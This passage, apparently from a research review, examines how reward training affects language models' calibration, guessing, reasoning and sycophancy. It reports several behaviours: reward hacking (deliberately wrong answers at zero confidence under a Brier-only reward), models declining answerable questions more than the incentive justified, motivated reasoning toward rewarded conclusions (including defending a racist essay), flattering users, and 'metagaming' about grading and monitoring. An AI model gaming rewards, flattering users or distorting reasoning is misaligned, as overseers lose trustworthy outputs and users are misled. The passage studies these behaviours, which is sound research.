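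A test-taker who wanted a high score and knew how likely it was to be right would not do this. Bad grading may have given the models a habit of answering, but they must also be misjudging how likely they are to be right or failing to act on what they know.

The same experiment supports another part of the argument, that grading affects what developers adopt. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this raised GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28, but lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the change. This shows how grading could discourage a remedy, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models grading has caused.

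The account is also incomplete because grading can reward a model for answering without rewarding it for sounding certain. If the grader checks only the date, "7 March, but I'm only 30% sure" scores the same as "7 March". Right-or-wrong rewards therefore don't correct a model's stated confidence when it is too high or too low.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a reward for accurate confidence. Their model gives an answer and a stated confidence q. It earns 1 if the answer is right, minus the Brier score of q. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

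p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The Brier score is strictly proper, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence, and −0.33 if it states 95%.

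They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
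|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only right answers made the model better at the task it was trained on. Its calibration error on that task was 37%, the same as its error rate, which is what we would see if its stated confidence were almost always 100%. Training reduced the calibration error only because more of the answers were right. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse.

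The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a separate run on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy of 72.7% instead of 72.9%. Just prompting the ordinary reward-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on the first task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 62% of the time and gives every answer 62% confidence, its calibration error is zero. A better test of this separation is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The model with the Brier term scored 69%.

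For the model rewarded only for right answers, the figure was 50%, so its stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability it assigned to the words of its answer did much better, at 72%, so the model was producing information about its own reliability that was missing from its stated confidence. A simple classifier that read the model's internal states reached only 55%, but a more powerful one might have found more.

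### When a proper score backfires

The Brier score makes honesty the best policy for a given answer, but the model also chooses which answer to give. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of 0%, its Brier score is perfect. The expected rewards depend on how much weight the Brier term has:

| Reward | Honest answer at 30% | Honest answer at 80% | Deliberately wrong answer at 0% |
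|---|---|---|---|
| Brier term only | −0.21 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Right answer plus Brier term | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Right answer plus double Brier term | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0 |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model does best by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, unless it is certain of the right one. If a reward for correctness is added but the Brier term counts double, a wrong answer is still best whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Damani and colleagues avoided this problem by weighting the two terms equally. A model that reports its true chance p of being right then earns p² on average, which is never less than the zero it would earn for a deliberately wrong answer. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic score can also bring the problem back, since logarithmic penalties have no upper limit.

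Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with Qwen2.5-3B in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they used only the Brier term as the reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. When they also rewarded right answers but gave the Brier term double weight, the results varied. On a version of the task with missing paragraphs, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for right answers. When the Brier term had single weight, accuracy was about the same as without it.

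The grader marked some of these answers wrong because the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%. That is arguably what we want from a model that doesn't know, and the 50% threshold for answering is the same as for a penalty of 1. But on one mathematics dataset, double weight reduced accuracy on easy questions from 53% to zero. Since the average chance of success was above 50%, some of those questions must have been worth answering, so training made the model decline more often than the incentive justified.

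Tan and colleagues designed proper scores that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence, or the reverse. A perfectly trained model would state the true probability under any of these scores, but the real models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

All these methods need someone to mark the answers. If the marking is wrong, the model learns to predict the marker's verdict rather than the truth. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, but it still compares that confidence with known right answers.

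### Reasoning toward a rewarded conclusion

Reward can affect a model's reasoning as well as its answers. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer one side of a choice, such as a safe option over a risky one, or a quick payoff over a larger delayed one. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to each training question, and the researchers used the best as an example to follow and the worst as an example to avoid. They also trained a model to comply with harmful requests.

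They then gave the models written principles that favoured the opposite choice, along with new questions. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to justify the choice that training had rewarded. This happened whether training had favoured the safe option or the risky one. In one case, the model wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

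Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated from 1 to 5 how far the reasoning was motivated by its conclusion. One of the researchers rated 50 of the same responses and gave the same rating as the model on 27, and a rating within one point on 46.

In the main version of most tests, the prompt asked the model for its view of the correct answer before it worked through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. Without this step, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly. The choices also mostly concerned preferences, so the experiment is better evidence that reward can distort how a model weighs reasons than that it can distort what the model represents as true.

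### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy or good judgment. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analysed human ratings that Anthropic had collected for training. Raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for such ratings sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

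*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) divides training into two stages. First, a reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which response people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This second stage can amplify a small bias in the human ratings. Suppose people prefer an agreeable falsehood to an unwelcome truth 55% of the time. The reward model will give the falsehood a slightly higher score, and a language model that fully maximises this score will produce the falsehood every time.

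A user's opinion can be evidence, so some agreement is rational. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model has a credence of 0.9 in the first. A user who is right 60% of the time favours the second. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds on the first answer by 0.4/0.6, which lowers them from 9:1 to 6:1 and the credence to about 0.86. The model should keep its answer but become slightly less confident in it.

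Models seem to defer to users more than the evidence warrants. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study which found that models moved further toward users' beliefs than Bayesian reasoning would justify. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a finding that models reliably agreed when users simply stated an opinion, and that claims of expertise made almost no difference. If the models were treating opinions as evidence, they should have given more weight to an expert's.

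The same paper reports that 11 models were, on average, 45 percentage points more likely than people to protect the user's self-image, and that they supported whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts. It also notes that researchers disagree about how much reward training contributes to sycophancy. One study found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but a later test on OpenAI's pretrained models did not reproduce this.

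Some evidence suggests that models trained for reward can still represent the truth when they say something false. *A Rational Analysis* cites work tracing sycophancy to the last layers of the network, where agreement with the user overrode facts the model had learned.

### Reports on current models

Developers report progress on both made-up answers and sycophancy. According to The Next Web (2026), the rate of made-up answers fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 made things up less and was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. However, Sonnet 5 was too discouraging slightly more often, which is a bias against the user's view instead of towards it.

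Models that know more don't always admit ignorance more often. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often models admit ignorance instead of answering wrongly. It still ranked first on the combined index. Similarly, *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of one set of factual questions correctly, compared with about 46% for the best earlier Claude model, but only matched the previous best score of 95.4% for honesty under pressure.

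Calibration is harder to train on questions that have no known correct answers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was poorly calibrated about the novelty of scientific ideas and overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were.

### Failure, strategy or neither?

These could be read as epistemic failures, because the models' outputs claim more than their evidence supports. This reading fits a model that states complete confidence in every answer and is right 63% of the time, if its stated confidence expresses something like a belief. It fits guessing less well, because a model, like a student in an exam, can guess an answer without believing it.

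Another reading is that the models are responding sensibly to bad incentives. Qian and He distinguish a model that has learned the wrong values from one that fails to maximise the values it has learned. Guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty would be an example of the first. But this reading doesn't explain why models told about a large penalty for wrong answers still answered so often that they scored below zero, or why models claim to be certain when they get no reward for it.

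Training may also produce a habit of guessing in a model that has no goal of scoring well. Evolution similarly gave animals a taste for sugar because it helped them survive, but an animal that eats sugar needn't be trying to survive. The evidence for such a goal is stronger when a model explicitly considers its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI separates this from cases where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test.

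The third reading is that models have no beliefs or goals in the relevant sense, so they are neither rational nor irrational. Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing is compatible with this reading, since it requires only that a test-taker's beliefs "can be viewed as" probabilities. A model's answers can be badly calibrated without the model being irrational, just as a thermometer can be inaccurate.

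Whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a model depends partly on whether a single estimate explains both its answers and its stated confidence. No single estimate did so for the model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers. When the reward included the Brier term, stated confidence tracked success better, and the model's confidences in rival answers to the same question added up to about 1, as coherence requires. On some other tasks they added up to more than 1, so even this model could be confident in two contradictory answers.
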